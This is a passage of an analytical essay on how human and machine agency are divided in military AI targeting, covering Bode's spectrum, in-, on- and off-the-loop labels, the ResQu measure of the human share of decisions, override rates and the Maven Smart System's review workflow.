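# Human and Machine Agency in Military AI: A Spectrum and What Moves a Practice Along It

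## What human agency, machine agency and the spectrum between them mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for jobs ranging from planning repairs to guiding weapons. In targeting, which means choosing what to attack and attacking it, people and software now share tasks that people once did alone. How much people still decide depends on how the tasks are divided, and researchers discuss this as a question of agency. Human agency here means a person's capacity to understand what a system will do, decide in time, and act in a way that changes the system's use. Machine agency means the part that a system's outputs and actions play in shaping a decision or its result.

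An intelligence analyst may have far more satellite and drone pictures than anyone could look through. Software picks out the ones that seem to show vehicles, and the analyst studies those and writes a report. A soldier may steer a small attack drone towards a vehicle by radio. If jamming cuts the link, software on board keeps the drone on course until it hits. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes products of both kinds. Palantir's MetaConstellation merges data from satellites, radars and other sensors and uses computer vision to find and track objects. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" that keeps a drone on target despite electronic warfare. People call both products "AI", and the article objects to this because a criticism of one often does not apply to the other.

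In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, proposes comparing such cases along a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgement to those that leave more for machine output. The spectrum orders practices rather than machines. A practice is a particular, repeated way in which people use a system for a task, so the same machine can belong to several practices at quite different points on the spectrum.

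### From data to attack

Both cases belong to a longer process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published military doctrine into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set the goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Forces carry out the mission, which includes finding the target on the ground and attacking it. Afterwards, staff assess what the attack achieved.

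*A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) describes how NATO divides the same work into six phases. Most of the paperwork between raw data and a target is done in the second phase, when staff analyse a possible target, vet and validate it, nominate it and give it a priority. Nominating a target means proposing a person, object or place for attack before anyone approves the attack. The process normally takes 24 to 72 hours for planned targets, and at most a day, often much less, for targets that appear during an operation. Danielsson and Ljungkvist warn that these phases are the military's idealised picture of itself, and that in a real operation they overlap, run in parallel or are skipped.

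Two kinds of technology are used in different parts of this cycle. A decision-support system is software that collects information, analyses it or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. It may describe a situation, forecast an enemy's movements or propose a course of action. Blanchard and Bruun find current or imminent uses in every phase except the first, setting overall goals, where such support is still mostly an aspiration. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is used only in the third phase. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines.

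An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Much of the argument about human agency concerns how well that person can serve as a safeguard.

The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages it independently. The drone with the lost radio link is also hard to classify. If the soldier had already locked it onto one vehicle, the software only finishes an attack on a target that a person selected. If the software finds a vehicle by itself, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. A buyer could not tell from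 the drone's label which way a unit will use it.

### In, on and off the loop

The most common terms for the human role place a person in, on or off a decision-making loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can veto. With a human off the loop, no person takes part after the system is activated.

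Writers do not quite agree on the middle case, in which the operator is on the loop. In Bode's description, such operators may have only a time-limited veto. Nathan Wood (2026), who is also lead author on *Stop Saying "AI"*, requires a persistent power to override in a separate article on whether autonomous weapons can stay under human control. A veto that lapses after a few seconds would therefore fit Bode's description but not Wood's. The labels also fit the two opening cases poorly. The drone moves from in the loop to off the loop within one flight, and the analyst's software has no obvious label because it does not carry out attacks.

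Bode's main objection is that a person can be present without influencing the result. Lawmakers in many fields like the rule that a human must stay in the loop, but the rule rarely accounts for what people need in order to judge well, or for how working beside a machine changes their behaviour. The result can be what Bode (2026), speaking at United Nations exchanges in Geneva in June, called nominal human control, in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. They may still take the blame. Bode's 2025 paper borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person whom everyone treats as the key decision-maker in a process they have little influence over.

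The other objection is that the labels describe only the last step. An operator who approves every attack may be choosing from a list that other people shaped earlier, when they prepared the data and defined what counts as a target. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that human agency has to be built into a system's whole life, from before development to a review after use.

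Wood accepts that an operator can press the firing button without real control, but argues that an absent operator may still have control. In Wood's example, someone sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it heats or cools the room as needed. The setting can be changed only early in the morning, and a colleague who gets ill from the cold visits that afternoon. If the room is too cold, the person who forgot about the visit is at fault, and the thermostat was under control all along. Similarly, a weapon that nobody can recall may extend its user's will, provided that the user has limited what it may attack and linked its launch to a definite human decision.

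The thermostat comparison suits some weapons better than others. An office is small and familiar, so the thermostat's owner knows roughly what can happen in it. Blanchard and Bruun note that anyone who launches an autonomous weapon must predict its effects from a distance, and that some uncertainty always remains. A missile that can strike only warships in a stretch of open sea over the next ten minutes is fairly close to the thermostat, but one that searches a town for a day is not. Still, Wood's argument shows that "off the loop" is as unreliable a guide to human agency as "in the loop". Wood and colleagues suggest that target-nomination software can be worse in one respect than an autonomous weapon, because people can hand over the task of deciding who might die while keeping formal approval.

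### Bode's spectrum

Bode asks about agency instead of control. Control suggests that a person directs and a machine obeys. Agency, which Bode understands as the capacity to make choices and act, allows for the possibility that the machine also affects the person.

American and British military documents mostly reflect the first view. A 2018 British Ministry of Defence concept note proposes dividing tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. Engineers have long called such lists MABA–MABA, short for "men are better at–machines are better at". Bode sides with critics of these lists, who doubt that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. When software takes over searching a screen for aircraft, the soldier who used to do it must instead wait for its reports and stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, which people do badly.

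The idea that replaces the list comes from actor-network theory, a school of thought in the social study of science and technology. Its followers use "actant" for "whoever or whatever takes part in the process", so a person, a database and a camera can all be actants. On this view, agency lies in the relations between actants and in what they do together, so examining the person and the machine separately cannot reveal it.

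Suppose the analyst's software goes through 10,000 pictures and flags 40, and the analyst reports three vehicles from those 40. The analyst decided what to report, perhaps very well, but never saw the 9,960 pictures the software had filtered out. The software's selection also depended on other people's choices, because somebody had labelled the images from which it learned to recognise a vehicle. Bode calls this distributed agency, meaning agency that arises from the interaction of people and machines and cannot be assigned wholly to either.

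Bode's figure presents distributed agency as a spectrum from human agency to machine agency. Its five practices, P1 to P5, are illustrations and do not represent particular systems. The spectrum has no units, so the figure does not show how far apart two practices are, though other researchers have built numerical measures of the human share. The figure compares practices rather than technologies, so P1 and P5 could be two armies' ways of using the same software.

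Bode advises militaries to use the figure to map their practices across functions and domains, and to repeat the mapping over time, so that they can see which way the balance is moving and ask whether they want it to go there. Repeated mapping could show, for example, that a unit checked every flagged picture in its first month and hardly any in its twelfth, even though neither the software nor the written rules had changed. A single mapping might show only that an analyst accepts most of what the software flags, and a loop label would not show the change at all.

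A practice near the machine end of the spectrum is not necessarily unacceptable. Bode expects machine-leaning practices to be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination, and leaves political and military leaders to decide how much machine agency to accept for each task. That is reasonable, but the two tasks are less separate than they look. Wood and colleagues note that software for processing intelligence can make the same mistake as software for nominating targets, with the same inaccuracy. A vehicle wrongly identified in an analyst's report may be nominated as a target the next day.

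Human and machine agency are harder to map when systems use each other's output. One officer may supervise several platforms that exchange data and draw on decision-support software elsewhere. Bode fears that many small shifts towards machine agency could add up across such a network, although each looks harmless when a planner maps it separately.

### A definition in three parts

Placing a practice near the human end of the spectrum requires a definition of human agency. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, the AutoPractices Project's toolkit of recommended practices (January 2026), offers the most usable one. Bode led the project, and 49 people from technical, military, legal, political and civil society work contributed to the toolkit. The toolkit defines the exercise of human agency as a capacity with three parts, all of which a person needs.

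The first is to "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects" in the relevant context. This excludes an officer who sees a score of 87 beside a name but does not know what it measures. It also excludes someone who understands the software in general but not in the setting where they are using it, such as an operator who learned on desert images and now works over a city.

The second part is to "deliberate and decide upon suitable actions in a timely manner". An expert with four seconds before a missile arrives fails this part, however well trained. A committee that makes a careful decision after the attack also fails it.

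The third is to "act in a way that can impact the use of the system". Suppose the soldier with the jammed drone sees on a second camera that children have run up to the vehicle. The soldier understands what will happen and decides that the attack must not go ahead, but has no way to stop it. At that moment the soldier has no agency over the attack in this sense. Whatever agency the soldier had came earlier, in choosing the target and deciding to launch a drone that would carry on by itself.

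That example is relevant to a criticism from some of the project's participants, who thought the definition concentrated on the moment of use. The project replied that the definition covers everyone involved in a system's life, including developers and buyers. The wording allows that reading, but it fits an operator more easily than a procurement official, whose "timely" decision may come five years before any attack.

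The definition of human agency describes a capacity, so an operator with the knowledge, the time and a working override might satisfy it and still approve every recommendation without checking it. Anyone mapping a practice therefore has to find out whether people use the capacity as well as whether they have it. The project also assumes that people act in good faith and with humane intentions. Without that assumption, a commander who understood a system perfectly and used it to kill civilians would score very well on all three parts of the definition. A high degree of human agency makes it easier to hold someone responsible for an attack, but the attack may still be unlawful.

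### Four functions, and two ways to misjudge a machine

Placing a practice at a single point on the spectrum doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from engineering psychology, separates four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can run at any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and engineers often grade the level on a ten-step scale.

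In the analyst's practice, automation is high in the second function and almost absent in the last two. The drone's automation changes when its radio link fails. While the link works, the camera acquires information automatically and the soldier does most of the rest. After it fails, the software analyses the picture, adjusts the course and completes the strike, and the only human decisions left are those the soldier made beforehand. Calling both practices "semi-autonomous" would hide which functions are automated and when.

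Bode cites the 2000 paper when discussing the MABA–MABA lists, which is a little unfair because Parasuraman and colleagues warn in their abstract that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Critics of the lists make much the same point. The model describes how a designer has divided the work, but not how that division operates in practice, which matters for the spectrum. A person who formally holds the deciding function may only agree with the analysis.

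Psychologists use the term "automation bias" when people rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, and "algorithm aversion" when they reject output that deserves trust. Bode calls automation bias one of the best-documented biases in this field and notes that it grows under pressure and stress, which are common in war. The AutoPractices Project treats both overtrust and undertrust as problems.

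Both definitions depend on how accurate the system is, so counting how often an operator agrees with the machine cannot reveal either one. An operator who accepts 95 per cent of the recommendations of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may be judging well or may not be paying attention, depending on which recommendations the operator rejects. Aversion also shows why more human influence is not always more human agency. A gunner who ignores accurate warnings out of dislike for computers strongly affects the outcome, but fails the first part of the AutoPractices definition because the gunner does not understand what the system can do.

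### Whether a machine can have agency at all

Many philosophers would reject the phrase "machine agency" because, in their sense, an agent has intentions and acts for reasons. By that definition, the soldier had a reason for attacking the vehicle, but the drone did not. Wood assumes that neither present nor near-future AI systems are agents. In Wood's view, they execute deterministic or probabilistic processes and do not make decisions or carry out actions in any meaningful way. Wood prefers to speak of their "action-outputs".

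This is hard to dispute as a point about machines, but it doesn't undermine the spectrum, because machine agency here means influence on outcomes. We can test for that influence without a theory of machine minds, by keeping the people and circumstances the same, changing the software's output, and seeing whether the decision or its result changes. If the analyst would have reported the same three vehicles whatever the software flagged, the software had negligible agency in that practice. Social theorists have long worked with similar ideas. Danielsson and Ljungkvist draw on Theodore Schatzki, who treats agency as a kind of doing that a human or non-human thing has when it starts or continues a chain of events. Bode's Geneva definition reserves intention for humans, whose agency is an "intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes".

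Danielsson and Ljungkvist worry that scholars who spread agency across people, databases and sensors lose sight of what particular people did, and they want human agency back at the centre of the study of targeting. A case they retell from the geographer Derek Gregory supports them. In 2010 the crew of an American Predator drone, based in Nevada, followed three vehicles down a mountain in Afghanistan while image analysts watched from Florida. Over three hours the crew came to describe the vehicles as a convoy, the adolescents as "military-aged males" and prayer as a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people, and the crew realised only afterwards that the victims were civilians. Cameras and data links made the attack possible, but the crew's own interpretation of the images led to it, and an account that stopped at "distributed agency" would miss this most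 important part of the event.

International law requires that human beings can be held accountable, as Bode stresses. Even when a machine has a large share in a decision, the people who built, bought, ordered or used the system remain responsible, though it becomes harder to say which of them should answer for the result.

Human agency is a capacity and machine agency is an influence, so the two ends of the line measure different things, and one can grow without the other shrinking. For example, an analyst who learns where the image software tends to fail, and has time to check it, gains agency even if the software shapes more of each report than it did a year before. Bode's figure does not resolve this last difficulty, because on a single line that practice would have to move in both directions at once.

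## How the human share of a decision can be measured

Bode's figure has no units, so two officers who place the same practice at different points on it cannot settle the disagreement. One candidate unit comes from engineering. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) defines a person's causal responsibility as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the human rather than the machine. It distinguishes this share from legal and moral responsibility and from the operator's formal duties, so an operator with full authority to override a system can still have a causal share close to zero.

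### A share of uncertainty

The model measures variation as entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication that expresses how hard a result is to predict. If a weapon attacks half of the objects it meets, someone who knows only that rate can only guess what it will do next, and the entropy is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If it attacks nine objects in ten, a prediction of "attack" is usually right, and the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it attacks every object, the entropy is zero. Entropy is the sum of each result's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed.

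Learning something relevant usually reduces the uncertainty, and the part that remains is the conditional entropy. Douer and Meyer divide what remains by the total:

Human share = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for entropy and the vertical bar means "given". Z is the action that the person and machine together carry out. The Ys are the machine's variables: its measurements (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of them (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). The human share is 0 if these variables let an observer predict Z every time, and 1 if they don't help at all. The model assumes that no random noise arises inside the combined system, so any remaining uncertainty about Z must come from the person.

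Suppose software recommends "attack" in half of all cases and "hold" in the other half, and an operator makes the final decision. The operator departs from both recommendations equally often, so the final decisions also split evenly and their total entropy is one bit. If the operator departs 20 per cent of the time, an observer who knows the recommendation has an 80 per cent chance of predicting the decision correctly, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The human share is therefore about 72 per cent. It falls to about 29 per cent if the operator departs 5 per cent of the time, and to about 8 per cent if the operator departs 1 per cent of the time.

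These figures are higher than most people would guess, because the observer knows how often the operator departs from the machine's recommendation but not in which cases. A share of 29 per cent does not mean that the human made 29 per cent of the decisions.

### An imaginary weapon

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that finds objects and classifies each one as a target or as "noise", which resembles a target but isn't one. One object in five is a target. The operator and the machine observe different properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The operator makes the final decision, and can stop any attack or order one against the machine's advice.

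The outcome depends heavily on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from noise. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions on ambiguous evidence, measures this ability as sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). Targets give higher readings than noise on average, but the two ranges overlap, and d′ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of 0 can only guess. At a d′ of 1, an observer who favours neither answer recognises 69 per cent of targets and mistakes 31 per cent of noise for targets. At 2.3, the figures are 87 and 13 per cent.

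The model's operator is ideally rational and knows how good the machine is, and so defers more to a better machine. The operator's authority is the same in every case, but the human share varies. It drops below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is very close to zero beyond three times. When the operator is three times as sensitive as the machine, the human share is almost complete. The share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are equally good, and 60 to 80 per cent when both are equally poor, since a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

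The human share rises when the operator's priorities differ from those of the machine's designers. Designers who fear missing a missile may set the machine to raise the alarm on weak evidence, while an operator who fears shooting down an airliner wants much stronger evidence. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is below 10 per cent when both require similar evidence, but 40 to 50 per cent when their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. In the second case, the operator has good reason to discount the machine's advice even though the machine is more accurate.

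Douer and Meyer also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of a decision, because the same information passes between person and machine in both cases. This result needs some caution because the model leaves out time, and a veto that lasts a few seconds differs from a requirement to approve mainly in the time it allows. The example's values are also odd, because the difference between sparing and attacking a non-target is worth only two-thirds of the difference between hitting and missing a target. That would be hard to defend if the non-targets were civilians. Douer and Meyer report that the pattern holds for other values, provided that the operator and machine share them.

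### Predicted, measured and felt shares

Real operators are not ideally rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the share people took and the share they felt they had. Sixty students in Tel Aviv acted as factory inspectors. For each item, they saw a rectangle on a screen, longer on average if the item was defective, and a red or green light from a classification system. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

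The experimenters varied how far the long and short rectangles overlapped, to give half of the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. Each student judged 100 items with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 in each set were practice. A second experiment gave 30 weak students two strong systems. One used the threshold that suited the students' own scoring rules. The other flagged defects so readily that it showed red for 80 per cent of items.

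| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, wary threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the average measured share correlates with the prediction at 0.98 and with the felt share at 0.94. The model ranks the conditions well, but a correlation can be that high even when some of the predicted levels are far off. The model predicted a share of 12 per cent for weak students with a strong, matching system, but they took 46 and 43 per cent. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better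 to ignore the rectangle and follow the light.

The students judged their own share fairly well, though apparently indirectly. In Douer and Meyer's analysis, their feeling of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. After every item, they also saw on the screen whether they had been right. Targeting staff seldom get such feedback, so relying on their estimates of their own share would be risky.

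Outsiders may be worse at judging the human share. Douer, Redlich and Meyer studied an Israeli dairy in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (2019). When a sensor there reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors reports a full tank as empty. An operator who suspects this can climb up and look, which costs about 750 shekels in delay, while flushing a full tank costs about 5,040. But the alerts are so reliable that even a suspicious operator should expect to lose about 748 shekels by checking and only 11 by flushing. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the human share zero.

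The researchers told five employees of a cheese factory about an accident in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The one control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the accident had acted mostly correctly. The other four, whose jobs ranged from the production line to the finance office, blamed the operator for the loss. Five opinions prove little, but the blame these four placed on the operator is an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

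The human share of zero in the milk example depends on the price of milk. If flushing a full tank cost more than about 330,000 shekels, the operator ought to check the alerts they doubted, which would be about one in ten. Much more is at stake in a strike on an occupied house than in flushing an ordinary tank of milk, so reliable software alone does not justify a human share of zero there.

### Influence without judgement

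The formula measures how much influence an operator has, regardless of whether that influence is good. An operator who tosses a coin for every decision has a share of 100 per cent, because knowing the machine's recommendation does nothing to help an observer predict the result. An operator who does the opposite of every recommendation has a share of zero, because an observer who knows the recommendation can predict every result.

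The measure can also give a low human share to a person who judges well. If an operator never looks at the software's recommendations, and both are right 99 per cent of the time but err on different cases, they disagree about 2 per cent of the time. The human share is then about 14 per cent, although switching off the software would not change the operator's decisions. The numerator includes only the human contribution that the machine's output does not predict, so an operator who independently agrees with the machine scores much the same as one who obeys it. Only altering the machine's output, to see whether the operator's decisions change, can distinguish the two.

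Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly measure quality. For a single past event, they score how much the operator's own information, rather than the machine's, shaped the operator's estimate of the situation. A second score measures how reasonable the chosen action was. To calculate the second score, an investigator lists the possible actions and works out the expected utility of each, given what the operator knew at the time. The investigator then subtracts the best action's expected utility from the chosen action's and raises e to the power of the result. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores 0.37.

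This test would rightly give a coin-tosser's worst decisions low scores, but the scores depend on the investigator's choice of units. On a scale with units half as large, a mistake that was one unit worse than the best action becomes two units worse, and its score falls to 0.14. In a targeting inquiry, someone would also have to assign a number to a civilian's life before calculating the score.

### When accuracy favours a small share

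The students who should have followed the light raise the question of how much weight a person's judgement deserves. Signal detection theory has a rule for two observers who judge independently and can each report how strong their evidence is. Multiply each observer's reading by that observer's sensitivity, and add the results. This gives the highest combined sensitivity that the pair can reach:

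Combined d′ = √(d′ of the human² + d′ of the machine²)

If the human is at 1 and the machine at 2, the two together are at the square root of 5, or about 2.24, and the machine's reading gets twice the weight of the human's. If targets and non-targets are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the human alone would be right 69 per cent of the time, the machine alone 84 per cent and the two together 87 per cent. The human adds three percentage points to the machine's accuracy, but only by deferring to the machine in most disagreements.

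The gain is often smaller in practice because a red or green light carries less information than a graded reading. For a person at 1 and a system at 2.3, the formula gives about 2.51, but Douer and Meyer put the best achievable result in the rectangle task at about 2.3, hardly better than the system alone.

The rule also assumes that the two observers have separate evidence. An operator who studies the same picture as the software will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion corrects little. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* similarly says that meaningful oversight is plausible if people keep independent inputs, but may be an illusion if they rely on the machine's. In Geneva, Bode recommended giving operators the chance to check a system's output against other data and intelligence. The arithmetic supports that advice, because another source can raise both the human share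 and the accuracy of the result.

A small human share may therefore reflect an operator's sound judgement that the machine is accurate. But d′ measures only the ability to tell targets from everything else. It does not show whether an attack on a real target would cause too much harm to people nearby, and a machine's greater skill at recognising tanks is no reason to give it more weight on that question.

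### Overrides and review times

A unit that lacks the data for an entropy calculation can count overrides, the decisions in which an operator departs from a recommendation. In the evenly balanced example above, the override rate alone determines the human share, so the rate has the same weakness as the share. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two operators each override 50. A careful operator reverses 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, which leaves 20 errors. A careless operator picks at random and reverses perhaps 3 wrong ones and 47 right ones, which leaves 94 errors, nearly twice the 50 that the software would have made alone. Both operators have an override rate of 5 per cent and, if their overrides balance, a human share of 29 per cent.

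Sorting overrides into correct and mistaken ones shows the difference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar on human oversight at Dagstuhl in Germany, similarly holds that oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

The direction of an override also matters, and a single override rate does not show it. In targeting, such a rate combines cases where an operator holds fire against advice to attack with cases where an operator attacks against advice to hold. Douer and Meyer distinguish compliance, which is how people respond to an alarm, from reliance, which is how they respond when the system reports that all is well. With the wary system, the students responded almost ideally to red lights but gave far too little weight to green ones, which were right 99 per cent of the time.

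Nobody can tell whether an override was correct without knowing the facts, and after a cancelled strike the facts may never come out. Plans and forecasts are even harder to judge. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. Pfaff proposes assessing how well people and machines together fit their environment, including whether they improve through feedback. This could be a better guide to whether a headquarters works well, but it would not separate the human share of a decision from the machine's.

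Examiners can solve part of the problem by planting recommendations they know to be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known-wrong cases in training. If examiners also scored operators' responses to these cases, they would learn how many errors an operator catches. Because they had changed the output themselves, they could also tell obedience from agreement, which the ResQu formula cannot do.

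Even a well-kept record of overrides needs interpretation, because a month with hardly any may mean that the software did well or that nobody was checking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, among the conditions for real oversight, that overriding a recommendation must not hurt an operator's career under a throughput metric. If superiors count approvals per shift, operators may approve recommendations they doubt. Pfaff cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people then watch it less closely.

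Time per review can help separate these explanations, mostly by ruling some out. If an operator approved a target before the supporting images could have loaded, the operator did not check them. A long review is weaker evidence that the operator did check, because they may have been doing something else. The ResQu formula has no term for time, so an operator who overrides 5 per cent of recommendations after studying each for ten minutes gets the same share as one who overrides the same percentage after two seconds on each. Douer and Meyer list time among the things a later version should include.

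The formula also assumes that neither the person's behavior nor the machine's changes during the period measured. Where people are still learning, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at intervals, which would suit Bode's idea of mapping a practice repeatedly. But a unit whose software and opponents change every few weeks may never collect enough comparable decisions for the calculation.

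### Whether one line is enough

The human share of a decision is a single number, so it can be plotted on a single line. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks such one-dimensional scales have misled designers for decades. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that the familiar ten-step scale of automation taught engineers to assume that more automation must mean less human control, an assumption his own writing had once repeated. He proposes a chart with automation on one axis and human control on the other.

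A phone camera is high in both automation and human control. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while the user previews the result and can tap the screen to change the focus. A landmine is low in both. Shneiderman places defensive weapons and airbags at high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the scheme and treats over-automation and over-control as distinct dangers.

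One of Shneiderman's examples of excessive automation shows why the second axis is useful. Boeing's designers left the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control system, MCAS, out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Describing MCAS in the manual and training the pilots would have given them more control without removing any automation. A single line from human control to automation would not show that improvement, or the improvement when the image analyst learns where the software fails while relying on it more.

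The best defence of the spectrum is that it shows a balance between human and machine influence. Bode writes of where the balance of distributed agency lies and which way it tilts, and a balance has only one dimension. The ResQu model defines the human share as whatever part of the variation does not come from the machine, so one share must shrink when the other grows. Treating the spectrum as a balance also clearly puts the landmine at the machine end, since no person decides anything once it is buried.

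This reply works only if the line no longer represents human agency as a capacity. When engineers improve the machine in Douer and Meyer's example, the human share falls even though the operator has as much knowledge, time and authority as before. A switch to coin-tossing would move the practice to the human end of the line. A planner who keeps the single line therefore needs to record separately, for each practice, what operators understand, how long they have, whether they can stop an attack and how many planted errors they catch.

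That concedes much of Shneiderman's objection. But his chart is no easier to fill in, because its axes have no units either, and the paper leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research. The single line is probably good enough for tracking one unit's use of unchanged software from month to month, but not for comparing an air-defence crew with a targeting cell, because a well-informed crew with an excellent machine could have the same share as a cell that has stopped checking the machine's output.

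## Which tasks the machine does and how people review its output

Two targeting cells can both require an officer to approve every attack and still belong far apart on Bode's spectrum. In one, analysts search the images, debate what they have found and bring the officer a case for attacking a particular building. In the other, the officer has much less left to decide, because software has already searched the images, scored the buildings and listed twelve of them, each matched to a weapon.

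### Describing, predicting and recommending

A decision-support system can describe what is there, predict something that no sensor has observed, or prescribe what to do. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives examples. Software describes when it labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. It predicts when it gives an 85 per cent chance that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, and prescribes when it adds that long-range artillery is the best response.

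An analyst can often check a description by looking at the picture, but predictions are harder to check. Software might infer where a convoy is going from its size, speed and direction, or from someone's contacts that they are a fighter, and a photograph can't confirm either one. A recommendation depends on descriptions, predictions and a view of what matters. Artillery may be "best" because it is quick, cheap or safe for the crew, and the officer needs to know which reason applies.

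The ICRC report warns about systems that merge these steps. When separate people identify the vehicle, judge the threat and choose the weapon, each can correct a mistake before the next starts work. If software does all three jobs and presents a finished plan, the person reviewing it may only be able to approve or reject it. An officer who suspects that the "tank" is a tractor can reject the plan, but an officer with no such suspicion is in effect deciding whether to trust the system. That decision gets harder as the system takes over more steps, because it could have gone wrong in more places.

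### Who draws up the list

Sorting data and nominating targets both narrow what a person sees, but nomination also changes the question the person has to answer. An analyst who receives 40 pictures of vehicles must still make a case that one of them is a target, while a reviewer who receives a nominated target starts with a case for attack and looks for reasons to refuse. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it, even when the formal decision is entirely theirs. For example, a system could describe the same record as "priority target, score 91" or as "unidentified man, nine weak indicators".

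People who review a machine's list of targets can choose only from what is on it. Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies from crossing a river, and the software nominates two bridges in a town. A third bridge, in open country, would serve just as well, but the software leaves it out because it has little data on it. The commander can approve or refuse the two town bridges, and may never learn that there was a better choice. When attackers can choose between objectives of similar military value, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to pick the one that endangers civilians least, but commanders can compare only the objectives they know about.

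Lists drawn up by staff limited commanders' choices long before AI. Defense One (2026) describes the usual American sequence. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of different strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for aircrews. In this sequence, the commander can ask a colleague why a building is on the list, and the weaponeer or the lawyer might object without being asked. If software takes over several of these jobs, fewer people can notice a mistake, even though the commander's authority is unchanged.

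### The Maven Smart System, screen by screen

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. Palantir now supplies the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon project started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in public in March 2026. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official called the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not cover everything the system does, and said viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The demonstration is still a good guide to what the product lets people do, though individual commands may use it differently.

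The user starts with a map. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the map drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Users can choose which kinds of data to display, but not what the sensors collect. Their permissions may narrow the view further. In *Target Workbench* (2023), Palantir's brochure for its target-management software, an imagery analyst sees only the columns for that job, such as targets under investigation and targets sent for approval. An analyst with that view would not see what later happened to an object they had identified.

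Computer-vision models search satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around each potential target. The analyst sees the picture and the box, and can confirm or reject the label. CSIS describes this validation as quick and straightforward. It catches false alarms better than missed targets, because nothing prompts an analyst to study a lorry that has no box.

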